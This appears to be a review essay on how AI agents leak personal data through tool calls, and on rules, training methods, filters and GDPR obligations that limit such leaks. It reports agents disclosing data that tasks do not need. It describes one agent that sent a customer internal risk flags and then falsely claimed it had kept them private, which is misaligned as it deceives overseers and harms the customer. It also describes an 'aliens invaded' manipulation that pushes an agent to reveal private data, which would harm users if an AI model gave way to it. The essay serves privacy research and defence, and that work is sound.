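In August 2026, Dong and colleagues tested whether a written privacy rule would stop a model from filling such fields. They gave five models a person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, along with a task that did not require this information. They varied how insistently other text in the task presented the details as necessary and how explicitly the model's instructions prohibited their use. All the data was synthetic, and the researchers captured the proposed calls without sending them.

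The models included at least one prohibited detail in 60 of 120 sessions. When they did, they included an average of 3.25 of the four profile details. With no visible privacy rule, this happened in 20 of 30 sessions. Under the strictest rule, which put the prohibition above any competing claim in the task, it still happened in 8 of 30. All eight cases involved Claude models, while the two DeepSeek models disclosed none of the details under that rule.

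These samples are too small to rank the companies, since each model had only six sessions at each level of strictness. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest overall rate, 21%, but 10 of its 24 replies contained no arguments that the researchers' software could read. The models are also older than the strongest ones available now.

The experiment is mixed evidence for platform rules. Several models broke a rule that existed only as an instruction to them, so the experiment gives little support to rules of that kind. But the output format had fields for all four details, which the task did not need. OpenAI's rule on minimum inputs would prohibit such fields in a plugin, and a reviewer could have removed them. The misleading claims would be harder to catch, because the agent read them during the task, in material that a store does not review.

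### Whether platforms enforce their rules

Defenders of platform rules can fairly reply that the audit describes an immature store. Carrillo and colleagues collected their listings more than two years ago. By 26 October 2026, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), OpenAI had disabled the creation of new GPTs in some business workspaces and was directing users to plugins instead. The audit's results therefore do not show how today's plugins behave.

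These findings do show that a platform's rule can go unmet when the platform does not check compliance. GPTs with outside connections were already required to have a valid privacy policy, yet more than a third had broken disclosure. Carrillo and colleagues found that 87% of the GPTs in their dataset were still public. They do not explain what happened to the rest, and creators may have withdrawn some of them, so the figure is not evidence that OpenAI removed any for breaking the rules.

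OpenAI now has more ways to enforce its rules. According to its guidelines, an automated review can flag incorrect tool labels, with a right of appeal, and OpenAI automatically scans skills, the packaged instructions that some plugins include. It may also reject a plugin whose tools behave unclearly. But the guidelines include no figures for rejections or removals and no examples of a plugin removed for collecting too much data.

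Better checks are technically possible. Carrillo and colleagues recommend that platforms compare a tool's schema with its privacy policy when a developer submits it, much as they did in their audit, and let users edit data before it is sent. They consider their method suitable for any platform that publishes such schemas, so researchers could repeat the audit on OpenAI's plugins. Checks could also continue after approval. The Rochester Institute of Technology's *New privacy tool helps detect when AI agents become double agents* describes AudAgent, a program developed there that continuously monitors how an agent handles data and compares this with the stated privacy policy. Neither method would reveal what a company does with the data on its own servers.

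A store's rules also apply only to tools in its own directory. The November 2026 census in *Ads for Agents* (2026) found 98,542 MCP servers offering almost 1.2 million tools. Anyone can publish such a server, and Anthropic describes the custom connectors that users add to Claude as unverified. Afsar (*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, 2026) selected 400 servers at random from an open registry and got 195 to run. Of the 2,766 tools on those servers, 58.8% lacked the optional safety labels, compared with 41.5% in a hand-picked sample. OpenAI requires developers to label their tools, but an agent connected to servers outside the directory will often have no labels to go by.

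Inside the directory, a reviewer can check which inputs a tool requests, but the model still decides what to write in them.

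## The case for agents that judge what is appropriate to share

Researchers who want the model to judge what to include in a tool call mostly work from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy.

### Contextual integrity

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that anyone who gathers or passes on information should follow the norms of the setting it belongs to. A patient expects a doctor to discuss a diagnosis with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer. Nissenbaum (2007) offered the theory as a way to evaluate flows of information rather than as a full definition of privacy.

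In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, Nissenbaum (2015) writes that such a norm has to specify the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, which she calls the transmission principle. Information may pass in confidence, for payment, because a law requires it, or with the subject's consent. In her example, a credit bureau sends a bank the credit report of a mortgage applicant who has signed a waiver. Without the waiver, sending the same report to the same bank would break the norm.

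In Nissenbaum's view, none of these elements can define privacy alone. Rules that protect only "sensitive" data ignore who receives it. People who define privacy as control over one's own data treat consent as the only term that matters, when it is one of many. She had already criticised reliance on consent in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011), arguing that nobody can understand all the relevant facts when they agree.

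Suppose a user is selling a lamp online and leaves the arrangements to an agent. The agent books a courier, checks the weather for the day and answers the buyer. It could give the user's home address to the courier, the weather service or the buyer. The sender, the subject and the type of information would be the same each time.

| Recipient | Terms | Is the home address appropriate? |
|---|---|---|
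| Courier | To collect the lamp, and for nothing else | Yes, the driver needs it to find the door |
| Weather service | To return a forecast | No, the city is enough |
| Buyer who will collect the lamp | In confidence, once they have agreed on a time | Yes |
| Buyer who wants the lamp delivered | None that would justify it | No, the courier brings the lamp |

Even sharing an address with a courier has limits. Nissenbaum considers it reasonable for an online shop to require an address for a delivery, but asks what happens to the address afterwards, who else may receive it and for how long. Whether sharing is appropriate can also depend on whose address it is. If the lamp is at the user's sister's house, the address is hers too, and she may not know about the sale.

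Radio forecasts required no information from listeners, so people have had little time to form norms about what a weather company may learn about them. Nissenbaum proposes comparing new flows of information like this with established practice, considering first the interests of everyone affected, then general values such as fairness, and finally the purposes of the setting. Sending a weather company a full address fails early in this comparison, because the company gains a record of where someone lives while the user gets much the same forecast as a less precise location would give.

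### Why the decision falls to the model

A fixed list cannot handle the lamp sale. If it banned home addresses, the courier could not come. It could allow addresses for couriers and ban them for weather services, but the agent uses the same messaging tool for buyers who need the address and buyers who don't. Whether a buyer needs it depends on what they wrote earlier, perhaps only "I can pick it up on Saturday". The application also holds that text, but ordinary software cannot reliably work out what it implies. A language model can, and the agent's own model already has the whole task in its context.

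*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri et al., 2026) describes a harder case. An aid worker asks an agent to email a logistics officer the names, family sizes and registration numbers of households that urgently need extra food. The agent finds these details in database records that also contain medical notes on malnourished children. Most lists of data to remove would include names and registration numbers, but the email is useless without them. Claude Opus 4.7 included the medical notes, which explain why the families need the food but should have been left out.

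This example shows why someone has to judge the whole task, and that a capable model may judge it badly. Supporters of this approach reply that models can learn to judge better from instructions they receive during the task or from further training.

### Making the model reason about privacy first

PrivacyLens, a benchmark that Shao and colleagues published in 2024, showed that models can correctly judge whether sharing information is acceptable and still leak it while carrying out a task. Shao and colleagues turned privacy norms into short stories and then into records of half-finished agent tasks, so that they could ask a model whether sharing something was acceptable and separately have it complete the task. When Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Privacy in Action*, the model identified private information correctly 98.0% of the time but leaked some in 33.1% of cases,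 despite an instruction to respect privacy. When it leaked information, its written reasoning rarely mentioned privacy and instead dealt with finishing the task.

Wang and colleagues responded with PrivacyChecker, a prompt that makes the model list each flow of information the task involves, using Nissenbaum's five elements. The model then answers yes or no to whether each flow is appropriate, gives a short reason, and leaves out or generalises anything it judged inappropriate. On 493 PrivacyLens cases, this cut GPT-4o's leak rate from 33.1% to 8.3% and DeepSeek-R1's from 36.1% to 7.3%. GPT-4o's helpfulness fell from 2.69 to 2.45 on a scale of 0 to 3. When the smaller Qwen3-14B judged the flows without writing down its answers, its leak rate rose from 15.9% to 30.6%.

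The researchers also connected OpenAI's o3 to working Gmail and Notion tools through MCP. With only the general privacy instruction, its leak rate rose from 17.4% on the prepared records to 26.3%. Failed and repeated tool calls had filled the context with irrelevant material, and the agent sometimes retrieved a confidential document but missed the public one it needed. PrivacyChecker reduced the rate to between 5.3% and 8.7%, depending on where the researchers placed it. In another 36 tasks that each used three tools, o3 still leaked in about one in six cases.

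### Training on examples and on people's judgements

A prompt like PrivacyChecker's adds work to every task. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) tried to train the model to make the same judgement itself. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Lan and colleagues used about 700 synthetic tasks, each with some details that the answer needed and others that it should leave out. The model gained points for including the needed details and lost points for including the others.

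Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* compares this training with a prompt that only tells the model to reason about privacy. The prompt cut Mistral-7B's leak rate on PrivacyLens from 47.9% to 28.8%, but the model's helpfulness fell from 1.78 to 1.17 because it also withheld details that the task needed. With training, its leak rate was 31.1% and its helpfulness was 1.84. Training also cut the leak rate of the larger Qwen2.5-14B from 52.9% to 33.9%, but Llama-3.1-8B's rate hardly changed, going from 18.2% to 18.5%.

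These tasks teach only a small part of Nissenbaum's theory. *It Takes Two* (2026), which reuses them, identifies three transmission principles in them: leave out unrelated information, share no more than the task requires, and respect the subject's consent. The scoring program also checks for specific strings, so it could miss a leak the model paraphrased.

Tamber and colleagues used human judgements instead. They generated 1,350 scenarios in which current models leaked, and showed 599 people pairs of possible responses to some of them. The participants marked what each response leaked or left out, chose the better one in each pair and explained why. During training, a second model used these notes to compare the agent's new attempts. The researchers also deducted points for very short answers, since an agent can avoid leaks by writing almost nothing.

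The table gives their results for Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters.

| Training | Leaked something | Left out something needed | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Lan and colleagues' method | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Scores from a model trained on the participants' verdicts | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Scores from a model that reads the participants' notes | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

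Only the last method reduced leaks without making the agent withhold more of what the task needed. Still, two thirds of the trained agent's responses leaked data, withheld something the task needed, or did both. GPT-5.5, without this training, avoided both faults in 63.2% of cases. Tamber and colleagues trained only small models, so it is unclear how much the method would improve a strong one. The scenarios were chosen because models leak in them, so the figures help compare methods but do not show how often agents leak in everyday use.

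### Choosing where to look

An agent also makes a privacy decision when it opens a source, before it has anything to disclose. *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to book a ride from an airport and needs to know the arrival terminal. It can ask the user, check a public flight-tracking page or open the user's travel account. All three give the same answer, but opening the account also brings the user's passport details and anything else stored there into the agent's context.

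Biéchy and colleagues wrote 55 tasks of this kind and ran them with five open-weight models. On average, the agents opened the confidential source in 30% of completed runs, ranging from 10% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 45% for Google's Gemma 4. When the user was unavailable, the average rose to 45%. The rate for gpt-oss-120b rose to 42%, because its apparent caution had come largely from asking the user. Telling the agents that a request was urgent made almost no difference.

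Instructing the agents to protect privacy and prefer the least intrusive source lowered the average only from 30.0% to 28.9%. Labeling each source's intrusiveness as minimal, low or extreme lowered it to 22.7%, and combining the labels with the instruction lowered it to 15%. The agents apparently needed to be told both which source was intrusive and that this should affect their choice. Platforms could supply such labels, although OpenAI's existing plugin labels do not cover intrusiveness. The experiment measured which sources the agents opened, not what they would have disclosed afterwards.

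### Recognising a risk and leaking anyway

An agent's good judgement protects users only if the agent acts on it. Wang and colleagues examined the 36 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 still leaked information with PrivacyChecker. In 18 of them, the model wrongly decided that sharing was acceptable. In another 11, it correctly decided against sharing but included the information anyway.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) found the same problem in tasks closer to ordinary work. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea each wrote six scenarios, including a refund, the arrival of new employees, a flight booking and a public help page. None involved an attacker. Each institute built its own test system, connected the agents to tools through MCP and ran all 12 scenarios ten times with each of three unnamed large models (two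 closed and one open-weight), for a total of 720 runs across both institutes. A fourth model played the user and judged each run against yes-or-no criteria, some for completing the task correctly and others for handling data safely.

In the table, the first figure in each cell comes from Singapore's test system and the second from South Korea's. A run counts as safe only if it met every safety criterion the judge could apply.

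| Model | Safe, Singapore's scenarios | Safe, South Korea's scenarios | Safe and correct, Singapore's scenarios | Safe and correct, South Korea's scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (closed) | 52%, 57% | 46%, 40% | 17%, 15% | 21%, 20% |
| B (closed) | 100%, 98% | 60%, 53% | 58%, 35% | 36%, 32% |
| C (open-weight) | 55%, 47% | 37%, 38% | 23%, 27% | 19%, 18% |

The agents met between 80% and 100% of the individual safety criteria, so most unsafe runs had only a few failures, but a single failure can send private data to the wrong person. Human reviewers found that agents generally recognised obvious secrets such as passwords and access keys, but did worse when the user pressed them or when the information's sensitivity depended on who would see it. In one scenario, a pushy customer whose delivery was late demanded the supplier's name and prices. On Singapore's system, models A and C completed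 this task correctly every time, but none of their runs was fully safe.

The refund scenario produced the clearest mismatch. An agent found internal risk flags in the customer's record and reasoned more than once that it must not reveal them. It then sent the customer a message listing the flags, and afterwards reported that it had kept them private. Baek and colleagues do not say how often agents recognised a risk and leaked anyway, so the case does not show that this is common.

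Model B had only one unsafe run in 120 on Singapore's scenarios, which suggests that leaks are not inevitable when a model decides what to share. But it mishandled data in almost half of its scored runs on South Korea's scenarios, several of which involved turning internal records into public text. A good result on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform on another.

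An agent that handles requests every day has many chances to leak data, and its behavior on one run of a task may not predict its behavior on the next. CIMemories, a benchmark whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026), gave models synthetic users with more than 100 personal attributes each. Over 40 tasks, GPT-5 inappropriately revealed 9.6% of the attributes. Running each prompt five times raised the total to 25.1%, because the model leaked different attributes each time.

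One response is to make the agent submit its message for a privacy check before sending it. PrivacyChecker's lowest leak rate with live tools, 5.3%, came from this arrangement, but the check still depends on a model's judgement.

### Whose norms should the agent follow?

Even an agent that always acted on its judgement would need norms to judge by, and people disagree about those norms. When two of Tamber and colleagues' participants assessed the same response, they agreed on whether it leaked something 78.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement may come from carelessness, but families may also differ on whether a relative's illness is private. The participants lived in more than 20 countries, but all were fluent in English. Tamber and colleagues warn that an agent trained on their answers may give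 too little weight to the expectations of people from other backgrounds, and that a single score can hide legitimate disagreement.

Diamantis, a law professor, raises a more basic objection in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*. To assess a new technology, someone has to choose an older setting to compare it with, then decide whether departures from the old norms serve that setting's purposes. Scholars have compared search engines with public libraries, for example, where a librarian should not reveal what someone reads. But Google might defend sharing people's searches if this put them in touch with relevant experts. Diamantis expects companies to win such arguments in court more often than individuals because they have more money and experience. His article is about judges, but a company that trains an agent has even more freedom, since it chooses the examples and the scoring, and nobody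 argues the other side.

Diamantis also cites McDonald and Forte, who argue that norm-based analysis can overlook vulnerable people. Giving a buyer the address where they will collect a lamp is normal, but it could be dangerous for a seller hiding from a violent former partner.

Nissenbaum's theory allows people to reject an established practice after comparing the interests, values and purposes involved, and she would rely on experts in fields such as health care and education to help work out the norms there. This answers the charge that her theory merely endorses custom, but not Diamantis's objection, because he expects companies to prevail when interests and purposes are weighed.

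In *Context Reasoner*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) train models to reason about compliance with established privacy and safety standards. Legal standards have an authority that a panel of paid participants lacks, but they differ between countries and do not specify whether an agent should give a buyer an address today or on Saturday morning. PrivacyChecker instead lets an organisation or a user write guidelines in an optional section. The seller in hiding could use it to tell the agent never to disclose their address to a buyer.

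Some apparent disagreements may also come from missing facts. In *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, Yi et al. (2025) used models' explanations of their decisions to identify what was ambiguous in a request. When the researchers supplied the missing context, the models made more accurate sharing decisions and were less sensitive to the prompt's wording. An agent could get such facts by asking the user, but frequent questions would bring back the burden of constant permission prompts.

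A user's preferences and answers carry less authority when the information is about someone else. The seller can decide who learns their own address, but if the lamp is at their sister's house, the agent also has to consider what she would accept, and it may have no way to ask her.

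## The case for filtering outgoing data outside the model

An agent can recognise a privacy risk and leak the data anyway, so engineers who favour filters do not expect better judgement alone to stop leaks. A model rewarded for finishing tasks tends to include whatever data seems useful. Explicit instructions only partly correct this. In a preliminary study by Li and Xu, 36% to 76% of calls, depending on the model, still contained unneeded sensitive data after a privacy instruction. They conclude that separate software should check each call before it leaves. Such a filter can apply the same rules to every call and record what it changed. It also works with models the developer cannot retrain.

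### Limiting what the agent can read

An early design, *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024), restricted the agent's data before the agent contacted anyone. It split the work between two language models. One, the minimiser, received the user's task and full profile and selected the fields the task needed. The other dealt with the outside company and had access only to those fields. The company could try to manipulate the model it was talking to, but it could not reach the minimiser. If a booking really required another detail, the user had to approve sharing it.

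The researchers tested this on synthetic profiles with 26 fields, such as age, medications and favourite food. In one attack, the outside party claimed that aliens had invaded and would strike unless the agent answered. After a single message of this kind, the share of private data that a Gemini Ultra agent protected fell from 94% to 45%. With the minimiser in place, the agent protected 97%.

People's real data usually mixes useful and private details. An old hotel confirmation may contain a useful preference, a home address and a card number in the same paragraph. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for such data that can generalise details as well as share or withhold them. Before the agent receives the data, the filter changes a home address to "departing from the Paris area" and an exact age to "adult". A language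 model derived the filter's rules from example conversations, with a separate set for each field of business.

In travel-planning tests with GPT-5, this filter alone cut the success rate of private-data extraction attempts from 88.5% to 29.3%. The agent's plans covered 98.8% of the required goals, up from 96.6%. However, an agent that has only "the Paris area" cannot later give a taxi the exact address. A filter on each outgoing call can leave the address in the agent's context and remove it only from calls that do not need it.

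### How ToolMinimize rewrites a call

Li and Xu's ToolMinimize, from August 2026, is middleware that sits between the model and the tool's server. It receives each call after the model writes the arguments and processes it in four steps.

The filter first sorts each sensitive item in the arguments into one of ten categories. More than 40 text patterns pick out items such as phone numbers and street addresses. Other rules cover indirect clues, such as sensitive facilities and professions that suggest a problem, like "bankruptcy attorney".

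ToolMinimize then scores the call. Li and Xu define its privacy cost as a sum over all the sensitive items it contains:

privacy cost = Σ (sensitivity × exposure × necessity)

Sensitivity runs from 1 to 4. Health data, financial data and direct identifiers get 4, location and family ties get 3, and habits and routines get 2. Exposure depends on who runs the tool: 0.2 for software on the user's device, 0.5 for the agent's own provider, 0.8 for an outside company with a data-processing contract and 1.0 for one without. Necessity is 0 if the tool needs the item and 1 if it does not, the reverse of what the name suggests.

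For the user with the oncologist, the weather company has no contract and needs only a city:

| Item in the call | Sensitivity | Exposure | Necessity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center | 4 | 1.0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1275 York Avenue | 3 | 1.0 | 1 | 3 |
| ZIP code 10065 | 3 | 1.0 | 1 | 3 |
| **Original call** | | | | **10** |
| New York, NY (after rewriting) | 3 | 1.0 | 0 | **0** |

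In the third step, ToolMinimize analyses the tool's schema to decide what to do with each field. It marks optional fields for removal if they contain sensitive data. For required fields, it has rules for common kinds of tool that reduce a weather location to a city, replace a calendar title with a generic one, and remove identifiers from a search query.

In the last step, ToolMinimize rewrites the arguments. It can remove a value, generalise it, shorten it or replace it with a harmless one in the same format, such as "user@example.com". If something goes wrong, it blocks the call by default, though a developer can configure it to send the original or refer the call to the user.

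The score of 10 depends on a schema annotation that marks a city as enough. Without one, ToolMinimize counts everything in a required field as necessary. The hospital's full address would then score 0 before any rewriting, although the weather rule could still shorten it. None of the 25 public MCP schemas that Li and Xu tested had such annotations. They estimate that a developer could add them in 5 to 15 minutes per tool.

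### Making a location less exact

ToolMinimize has two ways to blur a location. It can replace an address with the name of a city, or it can round coordinates. Rounding to *k* decimal places moves a point by at most half a step in each direction. At New York's latitude, the greatest possible shift is therefore

½ × √(111² + 84²) ÷ 10ᵏ ≈ 70 ÷ 10ᵏ km,

or about 700 metres with two decimals and 7 km with one. Memorial Sloan Kettering is at roughly 40.764, −73.956. With two decimals this becomes 40.76, −73.96, which is still in the same part of Manhattan. With one decimal it becomes 40.8, −74.0, across the Hudson in New Jersey. The forecast would hardly change, but a tool that calculates sales tax would use the wrong state's rate.

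A city's name avoids that mistake and does not look more exact than it is. But like rounding, it does little to hide people in sparsely populated places. A filter with population data could instead enlarge the area until it contained enough people, as Google does with the locations it stores.

### What the tests of ToolMinimize measured

Li and Xu ran 90 scenarios through three models, which wrote 307 tool calls. Rewriting the calls with ToolMinimize lowered the privacy cost by 90.0% for GPT-4o, 92.0% for Claude Sonnet and 81.2% for Llama-3.3-70B, with a median delay of under 2 milliseconds. All the rewritten calls still fitted their schemas and kept the necessary fields.

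A valid call can still be useless. When Li and Xu ran 20 scenarios against mock services, 16 gave an equivalent result. In the other four, ToolMinimize had removed addresses needed by maps tools that lacked annotations. On 50 other scenarios that they had not tailored their rules to, the cost fell by 89.1%, but only 60% passed the validity check.

The reductions also cover only the items that ToolMinimize detected. Its patterns found 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers. Adding a program that recognises names in text raised this to 73.9% and took about 26 milliseconds longer. A missed item goes to the tool unchanged but isn't counted in the privacy measure, so a filter that overlooked half the sensitive data could still show a large reduction.

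Li and Xu designed the privacy cost score themselves. When three language models rated the harm in 73 calls, their ratings had almost no correlation with the score, even after a correction to how it treats email. Li and Xu reply that the models rated nearly everything as severe, and that the score is meant only to rank methods. When Li and Xu varied the score's weights 110 times, ToolMinimize still scored better than the other methods that kept tasks workable. But if the score can only rank methods, a 92% reduction in privacy cost does not mean 92% less harm.

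ToolMinimize also works only on arguments, so it would leave any location in the client metadata unchanged.

### Asking the user, or testing in advance

*ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, November 2026) involves the user in borderline cases. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, March 2026) looks for leaks before an agent is released. In June, Shabista and colleagues presented a filter at PEPR, a conference for privacy engineers. It runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer.

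| System | What it does to outgoing data | How its makers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| ToolMinimize | Rewrites or removes values | 307 calls by three models, and 20 scenarios with mock services |
| ArguShield | Sends, holds or removes each value | 120 synthetic tasks with four models, tools from 26 public MCP servers, and 123 web tasks |
| AgentRaft | Nothing, it only detects leaks | 608 sequences of tool calls in four agents built for the test |
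| Raspberry Pi sanitiser | Generalises requests | Preliminary tests on a prototype smart-home agent |

ArguShield checks where each value came from, whether the task needs it and whether this tool should receive it, then applies fixed rules to the results. For a hotel booking, it allows a travel date that the user typed, holds a phone number from the user's profile for approval and removes a passport number that the hotel has no reason to receive. If the evidence is ambiguous, ArguShield requires the user's approval before the value goes out.

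On Fu and Fu's standard tasks, ArguShield cut the rate of unauthorised disclosure from 84% to 9%, and on high-risk tasks from 76% to 6%. Agents completed 97% of tasks, on the assumption that the user approved every request. A privacy instruction alone prevented more leaks, but task success fell to between 48% and 87%, depending on the model and kind of task. On the 123 web tasks from another research group, ArguShield cut the disclosure rate from 74.6% to 12.8%.

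ArguShield referred about a fifth of all values to the user, so a call with ten values would prompt roughly two questions. Real users might tire of answering them, and Fu and Fu only simulated the answers. When their simulated user refused everything, agents still completed about 93% of tasks, which suggests that many of the questions were unnecessary. Their software also judged what was relevant using the success criteria that the benchmark supplies for each task, which a person asking for a hotel wouldn't provide.

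ArguShield's remaining leaks were mostly minor. Of the values it should have withheld in standard tasks, it released 2% of those whose disclosure could have serious consequences, such as medical and financial data, but 55% of preferences, schedules and similar details. A company that collects many such details may still learn a good deal from them.

AgentRaft is for developers who want to find leaks before users do. It maps which tools can pass data to one another, writes requests that trigger each sequence of tools, and tracks the data from the tool that retrieves it to the tool that sends it out. Three language models then vote on whether the recipient needed each item. In Lin and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to email an auditor the date and amount of a payment. The agent also sends the card number and security code, because they are in the same file as the date and amount.

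Lin and colleagues found over-exposure in 347 of the 608 sequences, or 57%. They collected 6,675 tools from a public directory, but the four agents they tested had only 121 functions in total. They tried each sequence with five requests and counted it if any of them leaked data. Of the individual requests, 38% did. AgentRaft leaves repairs to the developer, and those that Lin and colleagues suggest include a filter that removes unneeded fields before a call goes out.

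Shabista and colleagues aim to reduce leaks significantly with little loss of usefulness, but they give no measurements in their abstract. Their prototype suggests that a home computer can run such a filter, but it doesn't show that the filter works well.

### When necessity depends on the task

Critics of filters can object that no schema determines what data a task needs. A city is enough for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella to a hospital, but a hiker needs the forecast for the summit. A rule that reduces every weather request to a city would give the hiker the forecast for the nearest town instead, and nothing in the call would show the error.

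The minimum personal data a message needs also depends on the service that receives it. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) searched for the version of each real chatbot message that had the least personal data and still produced an acceptable answer. For GPT-5, they could delete 85.7% of the sensitive details and generalise another 8.6%. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, they could delete only 19.3%. Models asked to predict the minimum directly tended to generalise details that could have been deleted. The search itself cannot serve as a filter, because it compares each answer with the answer to the full message, so the service must receive the full message.

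These results also support the engineers' case by showing how much data a capable service can do without. For harder decisions, ToolMinimize has an optional check in which GPT-4o reads the task and judges whether each detected item is essential. This raised the reduction in privacy cost to between 85.1% and 95.6%, but added about 800 milliseconds per call. ArguShield can ask the user instead. Both methods lose some of the speed and independence that made a filter attractive.

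Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents*, argue that a separate model should advise the agent, because a guard that can only allow or block a call does not help the agent write a better one. In their simulations, agents protected 35.5% of the private items with no defence and 47.0% with a guard. The guard sometimes approved a leak because nothing had stopped the data from reaching the agent. When the separate model instead gave advice after each tool result, agents protected 75.9% and also shared more of what they should. Against attackers who had refined their tactics, protection fell to 38.1%, although training the adviser further improved it.

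This is a stronger argument against blocking than against rewriting. Li and Xu found the same weakness when they built a version of PrivacyChecker that blocked any call containing highly sensitive data. Agents using it completed only 3% of tasks. That result is weak evidence about the original PrivacyChecker, which lets the agent omit or generalise the data and continue.

### Meaning hidden in free text

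Filters work best when each field has a narrow purpose, but many tools have loosely defined fields. Fu and Fu cite Shayesteh and Wilson's finding that 36.9% of 2,344 tool specifications for OpenAI's GPTs had at least one such text field, such as "notes" or "context". A pattern can find a phone number in these fields but can't interpret "the clinic where I go after work on Thursdays". In one test, ToolMinimize's rules for indirect clues contributed only 4 of its 464 detections.

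Email is harder still because the tool needs the message body, so the schema marks all of it as necessary. Without the optional GPT-4o check, ToolMinimize left in details such as a recent job loss. With the check, it removed all the detected items that GPT-4o classified as unnecessary from 14 emails and 7 other messages. A language model can therefore help with free text, but it can make mistakes, as the agent can. The checking model only has to judge the disclosure, while the agent also has to complete the task.

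Tool developers could reduce the problem by replacing general text fields with specific ones, as OpenAI's plugin guidelines already encourage. They cannot do this for email or web search, because those tools need to accept free text.

### Tools that need an exact address

Taxi and courier services don't work if the filter generalises the address. An annotation can exempt the address from filtering, which would probably have prevented ToolMinimize's four failures with maps, but the company then receives the full address.

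Even when a tool needs an address, a filter can remove the details around it. A driver needs "1275 York Avenue" but not the words "Cancer Center", the doctor's name or the reason for the trip. The gain is small if the company looks up the address to see what is there. Li and Xu accept that routing conflicts with data minimisation when the destination itself is the secret, and suggest sending no more than the neighbourhood unless the user decides otherwise. If the user needs directions rather than a taxi, an agent with an offline map could work out the route on the user's device and send nothing.

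### A filter that reads everything

To protect a user's data, a filter has to read all of it, including the items it removes. If another company runs the filter, that company also receives the data and has a fuller record than any single tool has. Logs add to the risk, and ToolMinimize logs every call even when the developer has switched rewriting off. Its GPT-4o check also sends the detected items to OpenAI, which may have had no part in the task until then.

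The usual reply is to run the filter on the user's own machine. ToolMinimize's basic rules need no outside service. OpenAI has released Privacy Filter, a small model that developers can run locally to mask personal data in text. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million at a time, and it scored 96% on a standard test that combines how many items a model finds with how often it is right. But it recognises only eight categories, which include private names, addresses, dates and account numbers but not health. OpenAI also designed it to leave public information in place, so it might not mask "Memorial Sloan Kettering", a hospital whose name and address are public.

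A local filter suits people who run their own agents. In ChatGPT or Gemini, the provider controls the connection between the model and outside tools and already holds the user's data. A filter run by the provider would not expose that data to anyone new, but users would have to trust the provider to run it on every call.

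## The case that privacy law already sets the limit

European regulators would say that a provider is meeting a legal obligation when it removes a hospital's name from a weather request. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers almost any organisation that handles personal data by computer, and it has no exception for data selected and sent by a language model.

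Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, explains this view in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). It describes an agent that notices a trip in an employee's diary, contacts hotels, checks exchange rates and transport routes, gets a weather forecast and buys the tickets. An office assistant or an outside travel agency could do all this with the same data, and the AEPD concludes that the legal analysis is the same in each case. An employer who would not let an assistant tell a hotel clerk about an employee's medical appointments cannot let an agent do it either.

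The UK has kept its own version of the GDPR since it left the EU. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its January 2026 report on agents, the ICO also concludes that an organisation's obligations are no smaller when its software acts more autonomously.

Neither document is binding. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the ICO expressly did not intend its report as guidance or as formal regulatory expectations. The AEPD wrote for organisations that use agents in their own work and left out domestic use, so its reasoning fits a company's travel desk better than someone at home asking ChatGPT about the weather. The GDPR exempts that person's purely personal or household activities, but it does apply to the company that supplies the assistant.

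### One call to a weather company abroad

Suppose a user in Seville has an appointment on Thursday at an oncology clinic in Madrid and asks an agent what the weather will be like there. The agent, which runs in its provider's cloud, sends the clinic's name and address and the date to a weather company outside the EU, and the application adds a user ID. Most of the GDPR's duties fall on the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data. Assume for now that the agent's provider is the controller.

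Article 4(1) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It lists location data among the identifiers, along with names, identification numbers and online identifiers. The clinic's address is public and isn't personal data by itself, but in this call it relates to a patient whom the provider can identify from the user's account.

Under Article 5(1)(b), organisations must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. The user entered the appointment in the calendar as a reminder, and looking up the weather for it seems compatible with that purpose. If the weather company used the clinic's address to choose advertisements, that would be a different purpose.

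Article 5(1)(c), the data minimisation rule, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. What counts as necessary therefore depends on how the provider words the purpose. If the purpose is to help users with whatever they ask, the provider could defend almost any detail as useful. If it is to get a forecast for Madrid on Thursday, neither the clinic's name nor its street is necessary. The ICO warns that organisations may set purposes too broadly to cover everything an agent might do.

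The AEPD addresses this problem by applying minimisation both to an activity as a whole and to each operation within it. When an agent answers email, for example, the step that checks the language does not need the recipient's name, and the step that sends the message does not need to analyse the text. By the same logic, a weather request is an operation with its own narrow purpose, and the provider cannot justify including the clinic's name by pointing to the assistant's other tasks.

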